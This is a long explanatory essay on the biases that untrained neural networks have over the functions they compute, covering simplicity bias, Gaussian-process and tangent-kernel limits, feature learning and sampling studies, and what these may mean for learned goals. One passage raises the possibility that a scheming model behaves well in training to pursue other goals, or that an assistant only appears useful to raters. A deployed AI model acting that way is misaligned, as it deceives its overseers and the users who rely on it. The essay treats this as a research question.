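# What Untrained Neural Networks Already Prefer, and What That Means for Learned Goals

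## Random networks as a probability distribution over functions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training searches for values of those numbers that make the function useful. The search normally starts from random values. A network with random values already returns a label for an image or odds for the next word of a text. Its answers are worthless, but random values produce some functions far more often than others, and this may affect what the network learns later. It is an open question how much of a trained model's behaviour on new inputs, and of any goals it acquires, follows from choices that people made before training on any data.

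The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A single unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds one more constant (the threshold term), and applies a simple curve, the activation function, to the sum. The popular ReLU activation turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The older tanh activation squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum. The architecture is the number of layers, their widths, their activation functions, and the connections between units.

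Training needs examples, which are inputs paired with correct outputs, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Generalization is how well the trained network does on inputs outside the training set.

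It is odd that neural networks generalize at all, because they often have enough weights to memorize their training examples and behave arbitrarily on other inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) quantify the problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* using a small task with seven binary inputs and one binary output. If a network is trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit every training example and differ only on the other 64. A learner that picked evenly among these functions would do no better than chance on the untrained combinations. To do better, it must favour some of the functions over others, and whatever makes it do so is called inductive bias.

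### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed looking for the source of that bias in the parameter-function map, which maps a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, the function doesn't change if two hidden units are swapped along with their connections, or if a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. Each function therefore corresponds to a region of weight space, and the regions need not be the same size.

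Now draw the weights at random from some fixed distribution. The function prior P(f) is the probability that the network computes the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the density of the starting weights, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall inside f's region. Drawing weights uniformly gives no reason to expect a uniform distribution over functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compares this to choosing points in a plane, where picking x and y coordinates uniformly spreads the points differently from picking an angle and a radius uniformly.

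Measuring this distribution requires a narrower definition of "function." Valle Pérez and colleagues used the seven-input task, where a function is a list of 128 output bits. They sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each list appeared. A list that appears once in N samples gets an estimated probability of 1/N even if its true probability is far smaller, so they left such points out of their plots. Listing every possible input isn't feasible for image classifiers, so Mingard and Rees's group identify a function by the labels it gives to one particular training set and test set. Two networks that agree on those images count as the same function, however much they differ on other inputs. This convention is sensible for studying test accuracy but more awkward for predicting what a model does in situations unlike any in those sets.

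### Two inputs, six functions

A single unit with two inputs and no threshold term is simple enough to work out by hand. Each input, x₁ or x₂, is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. We draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are four possible input pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions that assign a 0 or 1 to each pair.

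The input (0,0) always gives 0, because the sum is zero whatever the weights. The input (1,0) gives 1 when w₁ is positive, (0,1) gives 1 when w₂ is positive, and (1,1) gives 1 when w₁ + w₂ is positive. Each of the four combinations of signs has probability 1/4. When the signs agree, they determine all the outputs. When they differ, the output on (1,1) depends on which weight is larger in absolute value. Both cases are equally likely by symmetry, so each mixed-sign combination yields two functions, each with probability 1/8.

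| Weights | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Function | Inputs mapped to 1 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1 | 0 | 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 0 | 1 | 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ negative, w₁ positive and larger in size | 1 | 0 | 1 | copy x₁ | 2 | 1/8 |
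| w₁ negative, w₂ positive and larger in size | 0 | 1 | 1 | copy x₂ | 2 | 1/8 |
| both positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁ or x₂ | 3 | 1/4 |

The other ten functions never occur. For instance, "x₁ and x₂" would need two weights that are each zero or negative but have a positive sum.

If we group the functions by how many inputs they map to 1, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have a total probability of exactly 1/4. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved that for a unit of this kind with n inputs, every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ. They draw the sizes of the weights first and the signs afterwards. With sizes 2 and 1, the four sign patterns (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−) give counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Whatever the sizes, different sign patterns give different counts, and all sign patterns are equally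 likely.

Functions with extreme counts are more probable on average than those with middling counts, because fewer functions share each extreme count. The average probability of a function with count t is 2⁻ⁿ divided by the number of functions with that count that the unit can compute. With seven input bits, "always 0" is the only function with its count, so its probability is 1/128. Seven computable functions output 1 for exactly one of the 128 input strings, and their average probability is 1/896. A uniform distribution over all 2¹²⁸ possible functions would give each one a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

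### What one training example does

Suppose training supplies a single example: the input (1,1) should give 1. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each function given the training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S)

If the network has to fit every example exactly, P(S | f) is 1 for a function that gets them all right and 0 for any other. The rule then removes the functions that fail and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Here the remaining functions are "x₁ or x₂", with probability 1/4, and "copy x₁" and "copy x₂", with 1/8 each. These total 1/2, so rescaling doubles them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

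The input (0,1) is not in the training set. On this input, "x₁ or x₂" and "copy x₂" output 1 and "copy x₁" outputs 0, so the unit outputs 1 with probability 3/4.

Nothing in the example favours that answer. Before the example, the probability was 1/2, since only the sign of w₂ mattered. A learner that gave equal probability to all sixteen functions would stay at 1/2, because eight of them fit the example and four of those eight give 1 on (0,1). A learner that gave equal probability to the six functions the unit can compute would reach 2/3. So the rise to 3/4 comes partly from the functions the unit cannot compute and partly from the unequal probabilities of those it can.

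A second example, (0,1) mapped to 0, leaves "copy x₁" as the only remaining candidate, so the output on (1,0) is certain to be 1. A learner that starts with equal probability on all sixteen functions still has four candidates, and 0 and 1 remain equally likely on (1,0). But the unit's bias also means it can never learn "x₁ and x₂" if that is the true rule, because that function starts with probability zero and no amount of data can raise it.

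The denominator P(S) is the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the whole training set. In principle, one could train by drawing fresh weights until a network fits, which would take 1/P(S) draws on average, or two in this example. For larger problems, the number depends heavily on the target. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that if simple functions have large prior probability, a simple target may need only a few draws. SGD does not draw networks this way, and whether it favours the same functions is an empirical question.

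### Architecture, weight distribution, seed

The figure of 3/4 depends on choices that the example did not emphasize, such as the architecture. With a threshold term, the unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen functions, including "x₁ and x₂", and all the probabilities change.

The distribution of the starting weights also matters. If w₁ in the original unit is drawn with three times the standard deviation of w₂, the same six functions occur and the count of 1s stays uniform, but the probability of "copy x₁" rises from 0.125 to about 0.20 and that of "copy x₂" falls to about 0.05. After the same training example, the probability of a 1 on (0,1) is about 0.60. Multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing, because the function depends only on their signs and relative sizes. This is special to units without a threshold term. In deep tanh networks, the scale of the starting weights changes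 the function prior substantially, while in ReLU networks, according to Mingard and Rees's group, it barely does.

One draw of the weights might be w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.3, which makes the unit copy x₁. A pseudorandom generator produces the draw from a single number, the seed. The architecture and the weight distribution together determine P(f), and a seed picks one sample from P(f).

Evidence about any one of these is only weak evidence about the others, and they are easy to confuse. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from 25 starting-weight scales, with ten seeds at each. They measured "initialization memory" as the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, after averaging over seeds. The averaging removes most of the effect of individual draws. A training recipe could therefore score zero on this measure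 even if two seeds at the same scale produced networks that disagree about many individual images.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, varied the seed instead. They compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with the architecture the same within each size. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the runs' agreement on individual answers settled at around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in these runs the seed also determines how the training text is shuffled and packed into batches, so one cannot put the disagreement down to the starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) pulls the two apart by comparing runs that differ only in starting weights with runs that differ only in data order. Data order may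 matter somewhat more, at least for which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training.

Agreement between seeds would be no easier to interpret. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger language models become more similar again across seeds late in training. We would expect this if the data had overwhelmed the prior, but also if the prior were strong, because runs with the same architecture and weight distribution share the same prior. Comparing seeds therefore can't distinguish between these explanations.

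### Measuring simplicity

Much of the literature describes the prior as a simplicity bias, meaning that it gives higher probability to functions with short descriptions. "Simple" needs a definition, because in the two-input example "x₁ or x₂" is twice as probable as "copy x₁", and few people would call it simpler.

The standard definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. A function on a finite list of inputs can be written as the string of its outputs, so the definition applies to functions too. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. The constant matters little for long strings, but it outweighs any differences between the four-bit strings in the example, so there is little point in arguing about which of the six functions is simplest.

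*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* uses monkeys at typewriters to explain intuitively why randomness would favour outputs with short descriptions. With M keys, a monkey types a given string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times is enough to produce the 1,000-digit string 0101…, so the probability of that string rises to at least 1/M²¹. In a neural network, the random weights correspond to the typed program and the architecture to the computer that runs it.

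The analogy has limits. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) give a counterexample in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They filled a 32-by-32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by random strings of 0s and 1s, and turned each entry of the result into a bit according to whether it was below zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounted for over half of the inputs, yet an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The matrix is complicated, and its details determine which outputs are common. Because P(f) can be lopsided without favoring simple functions, showing simplicity bias requires measuring the complexity of the probable functions, as sampling experiments on standard networks have done.

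A string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, cannot be measured exactly. Finding that program would require running every shorter candidate, but some never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of those in advance. Researchers use compression instead. A compressed file plus its decompressor is a program that produces the string, so their combined length is an upper limit on the string's complexity. A string that doesn't compress may still have low complexity. For example, ordinary compressors detect no pattern in the digits of π, though a short program generates them.

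The usual complexity measure is a version of Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. Dingle and colleagues average the number of words from reading forwards and backwards, then multiply by log₂ of the string's length. Strings of all 0s or all 1s score just the logarithm, so a constant function in the seven-input task, whose strings have 128 bits, has complexity 7. A function that copies its last input produces 0101…, which is cut into three words (0, then 1, then a remainder that only repeats) and scores 21. Half of this string is 1s, so a measure based only on the count of 1s would give it the maximum complexity.

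The Lempel-Ziv score depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. A function that copies its fourth input is no more complicated in any sense that matters, but its string alternates in blocks of eight, takes four words and scores 28. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and judge it negligible when the ordering is itself simple. They also find that several other complexity measures correlate with Lempel-Ziv and with P(f), which is probably the better reason not to worry about it.

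### Why the prior might matter for goals

A preference for simple functions helps when the rule behind the data is simple, but it can mislead when a simpler rule than the intended one also fits the data. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, "contains grass" fits as well as "contains a cow". *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting simple solutions to hard problems because they tend to rely on superficial features that hold in the training setting and fail outside it. Held-out test images from the same source do not reveal this problem.

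Training data can also fail to determine a model's goals, and this is harder to check. Raters may give an AI assistant high marks both for being useful and for merely seeming useful, and the two may coincide in every training case. A scheming model, which behaves well in training as a means to other goals, could have the same training record. When several such functions fit the data equally well, which one is learned depends on the function prior, the path SGD takes through weight space, or both. An argument from random networks to the goals of trained systems therefore works only if the prior survives training. Measurements on short bit strings and small image sets must also carry over to functions as complicated as the pursuit of a goal, which is a strong assumption.

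## What the mathematics of very wide networks shows

P(f) for a single unit with two inputs fits in a six-row table, but nobody can write out such a table for a network with thousands of units per layer. Very wide networks are still easier to analyse in some ways than narrow ones, because an average over many independent random units is predictable. As the layers widen, the distribution over functions approaches one with an exact formula, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). A related limit describes how gradient descent changes such a network. In these limits, we can work out exactly what the architecture and weight distribution determine before training, but that doesn't establish how far the results apply to real networks.

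### Why wide random networks are Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and, for now, no threshold terms. Hidden unit j computes a weighted sum hⱼ(x) of the input x and applies the activation function φ. The output is

z(x) = v₁φ(h₁(x)) + v₂φ(h₂(x)) + … + v_Nφ(h_N(x))

All the weights are independent draws with mean zero, and the output weights vⱼ have variance σ²/N, so that the sum does not grow with N. For a fixed input, the N terms are independent, since each involves only its own unit's weights, and they follow the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of their sum approaches a bell curve as N grows, whatever the distribution of the individual terms.

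A second input x′ passes through the same hidden units, so z(x) and z(x′) are not independent of each other. But the pair (z(x), z(x′)) is still a sum of N independent pairs, and the theorem has a version for vectors, so the two outputs are jointly Gaussian. The same goes for any finite list of inputs, and a random function with this property is by definition a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero here, so only the covariance of each pair of outputs remains to specify. The kernel supplies it:

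K(x, x′) = σ² · E[φ(h(x)) · φ(h(x′))]

where E is the average over the random weights of one hidden unit.

Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks by repeating the step. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the sums entering the second layer are jointly Gaussian. Two units in the second layer receive the same first-layer outputs through different weights, so their sums are uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, independent. The next layer therefore adds up independent terms again. Each layer turns the previous kernel into a new one by a fixed rule, which depends only on the activation function and the variances of the weights and threshold terms. The resulting kernel is not random and does not depend on any labels.

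If the network classifies inputs by the sign of its output, a function f on m inputs is a pattern of m signs, and P(f) is the probability that a Gaussian vector with covariance K has that pattern. Any preference in the prior must therefore come from K.

### The correlation rule for ReLU

With ReLU units and no threshold terms, the rule is short. Let ρ be the correlation between a unit's weighted sums on two inputs of equal length. Dividing the kernel formula of Lee, Bahri and colleagues by the variance cancels the scale of the weights and leaves

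ρ_new = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), which for bits coded as −1 and +1 means they differ in exactly half of their positions. The rule gives 1/π, or 0.318, and this value is easy to check. A bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average of 0.399 after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Two independent ones have an average product of 0.399², or 0.159. The average square of each is 0.5, and 0.159/0.5 is 0.318. The inputs look more alike after one layer because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average product is positive even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

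Feeding 0.318 back into the rule gives 0.494, and with more layers the correlation tends to 1. Two jointly Gaussian outputs with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign, and so receive the same label, with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

| Hidden layers | Correlation of outputs | Chance of the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.71 |
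| 10 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

A network with two hidden layers and three pairwise uncorrelated inputs shows how this affects P(f). There are eight ways to label three inputs, and coin flips would give each a probability of 0.125. The random network gives about 0.25 to each of the two constant labellings and about 0.08 to each of the other six. Each constant labelling is therefore about three times as probable as each of the others, and the difference comes entirely from correlations between pairs of outputs.

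### Ordered and chaotic regimes

Identical inputs stay identical, so every such rule maps ρ = 1 to itself. The gap between nearly identical inputs shrinks with each layer if the rule's slope at ρ = 1 is below 1, and grows if the slope is above 1.

For ReLU without threshold terms, the slope at full correlation is exactly 1, and each layer raises any correlation below 1. All pairs of inputs therefore drift towards full correlation, but slowly, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly as one over the square of the depth. The rule does not depend on the scale of the weights, which fits the finding by Mingard and Rees's group that this scale barely affects the function prior of ReLU networks.

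Deep tanh networks have two regimes. In the ordered regime, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues explain, the threshold terms dominate. All inputs share the same threshold terms, so their representations converge on the same random values. If the weights are so small that tanh is nearly a straight line, and the threshold terms contribute half of the variance in each layer, the rule is ρ_new = (1 + ρ)/2. The correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs then rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three layers. In the chaotic regime, the weights dominate. Very large weights push tanh to its flat ends, so each unit outputs −1 or +1, and the rule without threshold terms becomes ρ_new = (2/π) arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.9 then falls to 0.71, 0.51 and 0.34.

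For any one random draw of its weights, a deep network in the ordered regime gives nearly all inputs the same label, while a deep chaotic one may give different labels to inputs that hardly differ. Experimenters can therefore weaken the simplicity bias by enlarging the starting weights and measure the effect on generalization. Very deep networks lose information in either regime, because the kernel ends up with the same value for almost every pair of distinct inputs. When Lee and Bahri's group made predictions directly from the kernels, accuracy was highest near the boundary between the regimes and fell faster with depth away from that boundary.

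### A theorem about insensitivity to the input

The correlations near ρ = 1 also yield a proof that random networks prefer functions of a certain kind. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, consider wide ReLU networks that classify strings of n bits. They take any input string and ask how many bits separate it from the nearest string with a different label. Averaged over random networks, and for large n, the distance is at least

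√(n / (2π ln n))

For inputs of n = 1,000 bits, the nearest input that an untrained wide network classifies differently is about 4.8 bit flips away. For a classifier drawn uniformly from all possible ones, the distance is 1, since some neighbour almost certainly has the other label. The contrast is larger if the bits to flip are chosen at random. A uniformly random classifier then changes its answer after two flips on average, whereas for the networks the number grows in proportion to n. In simulations with two hidden layers, it was about n/3, or some 333 flips for n = 1,000.

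A rough calculation shows where the two growth rates come from. Flipping one bit lowers the correlation between the old and new strings from 1 to 1 − 2/n. Because the slope of the ReLU rule at 1 is at most 1, the output moves by no more than about 2/√n times its typical size. Random moves partly cancel, so h random flips move the output by about 2√(h/n) times its typical size, and this factor reaches 1 when h is n/4. Someone who picks the most damaging bits avoids the cancellation, and each flip moves the output about √(ln n) times as far. The number of flips needed is then far smaller and grows as √(n/ln n). De Palma and colleagues measured the coefficient of this growth as 0.405, against a theoretical 0.399. They found the same growth in networks trained on handwritten digits, where misclassified images lay closer to a change of label than correctly classified ones.

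The paper adds that not every simple function is likely. Parity, which outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the string is odd, takes one line of code. But flipping any bit changes its output, so its probability under the prior is exponentially small in n. The theorem is about insensitivity to the input, and a function can have a short description without being insensitive. Any argument that infers "probable in a random network" from "easy to describe" therefore has a gap.

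The theorem also depends on the regime. For other activation functions, the n under the square root becomes n/s, where s is the slope at ρ = 1 of the rule for the whole network. In a chaotic tanh network, this slope can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer doubles it, ten layers give a slope of 1,024, which divides the distance by √1,024, or 32. At n = 1,000, the guaranteed distance would fall from 4.8 bits to 0.15, which is too small to guarantee anything.

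### Training as a linear problem

All of this concerns networks before training. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues found that gradient descent on very wide networks also simplifies, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, described what happens to the weights. For small movements away from the starting weights θ₀, the output changes almost linearly:

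f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. In a very wide network, the approximation holds throughout training because the output depends on so many weights that each needs to change only slightly for the output to reach its target. Changes this small leave the gradient practically unchanged. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the weights between hidden layers shrank in proportion to 1/width.

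The neural tangent kernel (NTK) multiplies the gradients for two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the output on x. At infinite width it is the same for every random draw and stays fixed during training. If the loss is squared error and the steps are small, the errors e on the training set at time t are

e(t) = exp(−ηΘt) · e(0)

where η is the learning rate and Θ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs.

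Suppose there are two training inputs, and Θ is 1 for each input with itself and 0.8 between the two. The sum of the two errors shrinks at a rate of 1.8 and their difference at a rate of 0.2 (in units of η), so the network learns what the two labels have in common nine times as fast as it learns how they differ. These two patterns, the sum and the difference, are the eigenvectors of Θ. With more inputs there are more eigenvectors, each with its own rate. The labels determine how much of each pattern there is to learn, but the rates depend only on the architecture, the weight distribution and the inputs, so they are fixed before anyone supplies a label. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), applying this analysis to realistic data explains why typical models tend to learn simple functions that generalize.

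### How this differs from Bayesian inference

Exact Bayesian inference with the NNGP amounts to keeping the random networks that fit the training data and discarding the others. Gradient descent instead takes one random network and changes it until it fits. Both procedures give predictions that have a Gaussian distribution over random draws, but the two distributions usually differ.

A single training example, input x₁ with target y, is enough to compare them. Let r be Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁), and let f₀ be the function that the network computes before training. After gradient descent, the output on a new input x is

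f(x) = r·y + [f₀(x) − r·f₀(x₁)]

The first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function, and further training on x₁ does not remove it. Bayesian inference gives the same formula with the NNGP ratio k = K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁) in place of r. If the outputs have variance 1 before training, the Bayesian predictions have variance 1 − k² and the trained networks have variance (1 − k²) + (r − k)². The two variances are equal when r = k, which holds if only the last layer is trained. When all layers are trained, Lee, Xiao and colleagues show that the networks do not in general correspond to the posterior of any probabilistic model.

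The mismatch means that even in this idealized setting, P(f) and the training data don't quite determine what gradient descent will produce. Neither procedure lets the data alter the kernel, though early experiments suggested that this might reduce accuracy only slightly. Lee, Bahri and colleagues compared NNGP predictions with trained fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ReLU version of the NNGP scored 55.7% and the best trained network 53.1%. On handwritten digits, both scored close to 99%. Wider networks also came closer to the NNGP. However, both CIFAR-10 scores are poor by the standards of convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The comparison covers only fully connected networks, which are poorly suited to classifying photographs.

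### Finite width

At finite width, the kernel is random. Given the outputs of the last hidden layer, a network's final output is exactly Gaussian, because the last layer's weights are Gaussian. But the hidden outputs, and therefore the kernel, vary from one draw of the weights to the next. The output distribution of a finite network is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, and the differences between them average out only at infinite width. Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, worked out the leading corrections, which are proportional to 1/width. The weighted sums in the first layer are Gaussian at any width, and the deviations enter in later layers. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) stresses that the kernel is not enough to recover these deviations.

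For an untrained network a thousand units wide, corrections of this size may not matter much. They are harder to dismiss once the network is trained, because the Gaussian limit holds the training set fixed while the width grows. Ariosto (2024) points out in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* that the width of a layer and the number of training examples are usually comparable in practice. Large language models train on trillions of tokens (pieces of text), a number far larger than the width of their layers. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, call the infinite limit insightful but say that real networks rarely reach it.

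How the infinite-width theory fails depends on how much data there is. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds that when width and data grow in proportion, the average prediction of a Bayesian network keeps its infinite-width form, apart from a change of scale, even though the hidden units adapt to the data in ways the theory cannot describe. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies larger training sets, comparable in size to the number of weights, where the network can adapt more substantially.

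*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) describes how feature learning might proceed. It analyzes how well an ideal learner could do on data from a "teacher" network whose hidden units, or features, differ in strength. As the data increase, features become learnable one at a time, each in a sharp transition when its signal passes a threshold. The order of learning depends on the strength of each feature in the target, whereas in the tangent-kernel limit the order is fixed independently of the target. The derivation is partly heuristic and concerns an ideal learner rather than gradient descent, so the same sequence of transitions may not appear in every trained network.

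### Learned features

A wide network's kernel can change during training. According to Simon and colleagues, whether it does depends on how much the last layer is scaled down. The usual factor of 1/√width gives the "lazy" regime described above, in which hidden representations barely change. A factor of 1/width makes the initial output vanish at infinite width, so the hidden weights have to move much further for the output to reach the targets. In this "rich" regime, the representations adapt to the task.

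Finite networks behave the same way. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a teacher network with three. Only a multiplier on the output varies. With a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

This experiment is a problem for any theory that relies only on P(f). Multiplying an output by a positive number never changes its sign, so if these networks were classifiers, both would have the same prior over labellings and the same posterior given any set of labels. They would still learn in different ways. Any difference in how they generalize must therefore come from training, and someone who knew P(f) perfectly could not predict it.

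The difference between rich and lazy learning can be large. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies whether a network can tell if two symbols are the same, including symbols it has not seen before. Rich networks developed hidden weights that compare the two symbols, and they generalized after training on enough symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical differences between "same" and "different" examples and needed much more data, especially when the inputs had many dimensions. Sameness is a very simple concept, but the initial kernel does not make it easy to learn.

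The fixed-kernel theory misleads most when the initial kernel suits the task badly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that in the rich regime the kernel evolves towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the data needed in such cases. By contrast, the NNGP's representations do not depend on the training target (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, *Lecture notes*, 2026).

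Something like the lazy limit may apply to large models in one setting, fine-tuning, which is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear in the weights. But the linear approximation is taken around the pretrained weights, so the kernel that determines what the model learns easily comes from earlier training, and theorems about random networks don't describe it.

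### Transformers

Current language models are transformers, and the Gaussian argument fails for their attention layers even before training. An attention layer has several "heads" working in parallel. Each head computes a similarity score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into proportions, and uses them to average information across the text. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) shows that with the standard scaling, the scores remain random however wide the layer is. The output is Gaussian for any given set of scores, but the scores differ from one random initialization to the next, so the overall distribution is not Gaussian.

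Some earlier work avoided this by letting the number of heads go to infinity, though practical models use between 1 and 128. Other work shrank all the scores to zero, so the attention layer no longer compared tokens. Depth raises a similar problem. Simon and colleagues report that two ways of scaling the layers as their number grows lead transformers to different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

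Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) calculate in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* that a simplified attention model would need a width of more than 10²⁴ to approach its tangent-kernel limit on handwritten digits. This number is weak evidence about language models because the attention in their main model has no trainable weights and compares training examples with one another instead of tokens within one input.

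Some predictions might still hold whether or not features change. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, ask which procedures an infinitely wide transformer can learn to apply to ever larger problems with only a little extra training as the size grows. They prove that in the lazy regime it cannot do this for tasks whose required computation grows faster than about the cube of the input length. If finite networks converge to their limits fast enough, the bound tightens to the square and also covers the rich regime. Learning features can greatly reduce the data a network needs, but on this account it doesn't let the network learn procedures that require more computation.

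In the experiments, transformers learned to sort, to match strings (on average, with some variation between seeds) and to continue a repeated sequence. They failed at finding shortest paths, solving a network-flow problem and parsing a formal grammar. Only the parsing failure follows from the bound. The other two tasks require little enough computation to fall within it, so something else must have caused those failures. The results also concern single predictions, without the intermediate steps that a language model can write out.

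Davidovich and Ringel describe a bias against long running times, which is different from a bias against long descriptions because a program of a few lines can take a very long time to run. Parity is quick to compute and short to write down, yet random wide ReLU networks almost never produce it.

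## What sampling random networks shows about simplicity

Because of exceptions like parity, arguments about short descriptions need checking against the functions that random networks compute. The most direct check is to draw weights at random, record the resulting function, and repeat until the common functions have appeared many times. This only works if there are few possible input combinations, so most of the evidence comes from networks with seven binary inputs.

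### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues used networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Such a network has 2,001 weights and threshold terms, and it can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions on its inputs. When they drew the weights at random, some functions came up again and again. If all the functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a compression score that is 7 for constant functions and 21 for a function that copies its last input. Switching between a bell curve and a uniform distribution for the weights, or changing the variance, made little difference.

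The group then ranked the functions from most to least common. The function at rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r)

This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies. The second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. The fit has no adjustable parameters, since the constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is where the often-repeated figure of 39 orders of magnitude comes from.

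Most of that range is extrapolation. Ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so the experiment covers about eight orders of magnitude. The estimates for the other thirty or so are based on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape. If it does, functions with probabilities above 10⁻¹⁰ would account for only about 22% of draws. The other 78% or so would produce functions so rare that each would be expected to appear less than once in the experiment. The simple functions that recur would therefore make up a minority of draws, even though each is far more probable than any of the rare ones.

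### An upper limit on probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. The limit for the function that copies the last input is then 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) times lower than the limit for a constant function.

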